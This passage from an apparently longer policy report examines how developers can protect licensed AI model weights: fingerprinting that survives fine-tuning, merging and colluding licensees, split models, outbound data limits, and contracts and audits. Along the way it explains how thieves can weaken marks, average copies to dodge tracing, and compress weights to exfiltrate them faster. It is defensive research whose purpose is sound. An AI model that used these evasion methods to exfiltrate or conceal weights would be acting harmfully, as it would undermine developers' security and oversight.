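A thief may alter a model to remove its mark, and an honest customer may damage the mark by retraining the model for its own purposes. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98 percent of the positions after 300 steps of further training, though this was a light test because each step used only two examples. Fei, Dai and colleagues trained a marked image generator for 10,000 steps and could still read more than 90 percent of its mark (*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, 2026).

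A developer can also mark a model by training it to give unusual but sensible answers to secret questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into a model with 8 billion weights without much loss of quality. When they started with 8,192 pairs, over 60 percent survived an ordinary round of further training. The mark still works if many pairs are lost, because even a few dozen correct answers are hard to explain as coincidence. The developer also needs spare pairs, because once it has asked a question, the thief may recognise that question and block it.

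Compression also alters the weights, and the leaked copy of miqu was already quantised. In tests by Liu and colleagues, quantisation mostly left the mark readable until it had made the model useless. Removing a quarter of the experts made the mark harder to read with the secret phrases, which then revealed only 69 to 77 percent of the positions. Comparing the weights with the original still revealed them all. A developer is therefore much better able to read the mark if it can get the leaked file than if it can only query the model.

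Merging a marked model with a different one is a harder case. Liu and colleagues tested merging only between marked copies of the same model. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists merging among the threats to question-and-answer marks, and notes that outsiders may also be able to discover and weaken such marks.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, record how a model transforms text from layer to layer instead of adding a mark to it. They report that this pattern survives merging, further training and compression. The pattern can show that a suspect model descends from the developer's, but not which licensee's copy it came from, because all the licensed copies have the same ancestor.

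### Licensees who combine their copies

Two dishonest licensees can average their weights, much as A and B combined their keys. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, each mark was a string of 48 ones and zeros. Two random strings agree in about 24 places, and averaging makes the other 24 roughly random. The result should match each licensee's mark in about 36 places, or 75 percent, which is close to what the team measured for several existing methods. The team required at least 41 matches to accuse anyone, so this was too few. The averaged model still produced good images.

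Longer codes help trace larger groups of colluders. The table gives the largest group in which Liu and colleagues identified at least one member in every trial.

| Licensee's code | Prepared sets of changes | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 values | 32 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 values | 64 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 values | 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

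More licensees make tracing harder because different groups can produce the same average. Suppose the codes have only two positions. Averaging the copies marked 1-1 and 2-2 gives an equal mixture of 1 and 2 in both positions, and so does averaging 1-2 and 2-1. The developer can't tell which pair is guilty, so it should accuse nobody. Such coincidences are rarer with longer codes and fewer licensees.

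Licensees can also keep their copies separate, ask each one the same question and suppress the answer if the copies' answers differ. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues put each secret question in a random selection of copies. Colluders' copies then have some questions in common, which comparing answers can't expose. When a suspect model answers a question correctly, every licensee whose copy contains that question gets a point. With 2,048 questions, each in about 24 percent of the copies, a licensee who leaked alone would score about 498 points and an innocent one about 121. With more questions, the method almost always identified a member of a group of three colluders.

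Larger groups are much harder to catch. For a group of *K* licensees, the number of questions needed for the researchers' guarantee grows in proportion to 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1). Three colluders require about 20 times as many questions as two, and four require about 25 times as many as three. The guarantee also covers catching only one member of the group. But the colluders have to run all their copies for every question, which multiplies their costs.

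Fei and colleagues tried to make collusion useless instead of tracing it. They rearranged part of each copy differently without changing its output, so that averaging two copies mixed up unrelated numbers. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the averaged model's score rose from about 24 to 80. However, a single leaked copy still works as well as ever. The protection may also be weaker than it looks, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could reverse much of the effect of a similar rearrangement in a language model.

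### Deterrence and blame

Tracing doesn't stop anyone from running a leaked model. Strangers could run miqu despite its watermark, and a better watermark would not have changed that. But if the employee who posted miqu had known that the file would identify his company, he might have kept it to himself. With tracing, the developer also knows which licensee to investigate before sending out another model. Tracing is less of a deterrent to a foreign intelligence agency, which has little to fear from a lawsuit and may never let the developer see the stolen copy.

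A mark shows which copy leaked, not who took it. If burglars steal a hospital's model, the mark leads to the hospital. Xing was in a similar position in 1999. The contract should therefore specify what a licensee owes if its copy leaks without its knowledge.

The licensee could also reply that the developer leaked the copy. With the method of Liu and colleagues, a developer or an employee with access to the codes can make any licensee's version in a few seconds. Evidence from a mark would be more convincing if an outside party kept the list of codes and the developer logged every copy it made.

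### Keeping part of the model back

A DVD customer had everything needed to play a film at home, so the studios could not refuse access later. A model developer can avoid this problem by giving the licensee an incomplete copy. The licensee runs most of the model, and the developer's server does the rest of the calculation. If the developer ends the service, the copy stops giving useful answers.

The main drawback is delay, because a language model writes its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Suppose a complete local model takes 20 milliseconds per token, and a message to the developer's server and back takes 50. A 500-token answer would take 10 seconds on the complete model, 35 seconds with one exchange per token, and nearly 17 minutes if each token needed an exchange at each of 40 layers. The design therefore has to keep exchanges to a minimum. Sending intermediate results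 to the developer may also reveal information about a hospital's patients.

The missing part can instead stay in protected hardware on the licensee's premises. This avoids the network delay, but the protected part of a small device may be slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), a study of models on such devices, reports that running a whole model there can take up to 50 times as long. When the study tested several designs that protect only some layers, attackers could still steal much of what the designs were supposed to protect. Its own design separates the public and private weights before training, so all the private ones can stay in the protected part. According to the study, this was as secure as protecting the whole model and added less than a tenth of the delay of earlier split designs.

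Whether someone can rebuild a missing part depends on its size and on what the licensee can observe. A licensee sees the missing part's inputs and outputs, and may be able to train a substitute from enough examples. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that recovered a model's exact final layer using only its online service. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* found that an attacker could recover the original weights from TaylorMLP, a related method that gives customers some of the weights in a converted form.

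However, when Fei and colleagues removed the small module that carries the mark in their image generator, its quality score worsened from about 24 to 185, so even a small missing part can ruin a model. They expected repairs to take considerable effort but didn't test this.

An incomplete copy is therefore most useful against a licensee who decides to keep the model only after the contract ends, when it is too late to collect examples from the server. A licensee who plans the theft from the beginning can collect them while the service is still running. The developer can withhold more of the model, but eventually this amounts to hosted access.

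### Limiting how fast data can leave

An owner of a large model can also slow copying by limiting the speed of the connection out of the data centre. A one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

The extra time helps only if somebody is looking for the theft. An owner with a 1 percent chance of noticing it each day would catch a 93-day transfer about 61 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of only 0.1 percent, at which the owner would catch it about 9 percent of the time.

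The limit can't be lower than the traffic that honest users need. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. With their figures, a hospital with 1,000 users would need these allowances:

| What the hospital's users receive | Daily allowance | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text each | 30 megabytes | 91 years |
| The same text, one image and 30 minutes of speech each | 30 gigabytes | 33 days |

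These times assume that the thief uses the entire allowance, which would leave none for the users and attract attention. A hospital that needs speech can still have a strict limit if it produces the speech on a separate machine, so that the machine with the weights sends only text. Brown and colleagues recommend this kind of internal limit. It protects a small licensee more easily than a public service, since a service with 100 million users would send about 3 terabytes of text a day.

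Brown and colleagues reported in January 2026 that compressing a model before stealing it could shorten the transfer from months to days. They also tested three defences:

- They trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress. This increased the size of the compressed file by only about 3 to 10 percent.
- They considered rearranging the weights at regular intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could undo this for a single layer at little cost, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder.
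- They added a 128-bit watermark recording when and where a copy was in use. It took 0.1 seconds to calculate and survived a short period of further training, but they did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose.

They favoured the watermark because it was cheap and worked well, but it only helps after the theft. The limit on outgoing data still seems the most useful measure for slowing a thief down. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, which rely on the large size of its models.

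In 1999 DVD Rip could copy a decrypted film as fast as the customer's computer allowed, and the studios had no control over that computer. A limit on outgoing data addresses this problem if someone other than the thief controls the connection. It doesn't stop an employee with a portable drive, and it doesn't protect the 32-byte key to a sealed copy, which is short enough to write on paper.

### Fewer holders and less capable copies

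The DVD industry needed many companies to make players, and by 2009 it had more than 300 licensees. One badly protected product was enough to expose the system. If each holder of a model had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10 percent with 10 holders and about 95 percent with 300. The 1 percent is invented, but the risk rises with the number of holders, so a developer should offer hosted access to customers who don't need a copy.

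The number of copies at each licensee matters too. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an earlier RAND report, recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to the weights. Backups and the weights on test machines count as copies, because a thief can use those as well.

A developer can also license a less capable model, so that a leak doesn't expose everything the full model can do. A single DVD player key, by contrast, opened nearly every film on the market at full quality. A hospital that wants to summarise medical notes doesn't need a model that can also find flaws in software, so a smaller model trained for its work may serve it just as well. Licensing the smaller model limits harm more reliably than training the full model to refuse dangerous requests, because a thief can remove the refusals but can't easily add abilities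 the model never had.

Handing out only older models can serve the same purpose. Mistral lost little from the miqu leak partly because the model was already old. If a developer waits until open-weight models have caught up before it hands out copies, a leak adds little to what anyone can already download. But its customers can then download a comparable model for free, so waiting only works if they are paying for something else, such as support or special training.

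### What partners agree to do

The DVD licence had strict rules about safes and sign-in sheets, but Xing's key leaked from a product on sale to the public. A contract for model weights should therefore focus on the machines that run the model. It can require the licensee to list those machines, record who uses them, keep the outflow limit in place and delete every copy when the contract ends. A large penalty may help less than it seems, because a licensee such as a hospital could not repay what a leading model costs to develop.

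Some security policies already cover partners. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for developers of the most capable models to keep a register of every device and location where they store unpublished weights. With such a register, a developer would at least know where to look after a leak.

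Audits can check whether licensees keep their promises. An inspector who had taken XingDVD apart before it went on sale might have found the key as easily as the hackers did. Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked methods for auditing AI companies and systems as their seventh most important priority. Several people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. The agenda discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it. The recommendation is reasonable in any case, because a developer can't see inside a licensee's building.

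The same experts ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance and incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness. The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, after they learn of it. A developer can't report or investigate a theft that its licensee hasn't told it about, so the contract needs to give the licensee a shorter deadline for telling the developer. It should also require the licensee to report suspected breaches, because confirming one can take weeks, as it did at Fireworks.

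Requiring licensees to report leaks promptly addresses the delay that led the DVD industry to lose its trade-secret case in California. But a licensee can only report a leak it has noticed, and Xing may well have learned of its own leak from DeCSS.
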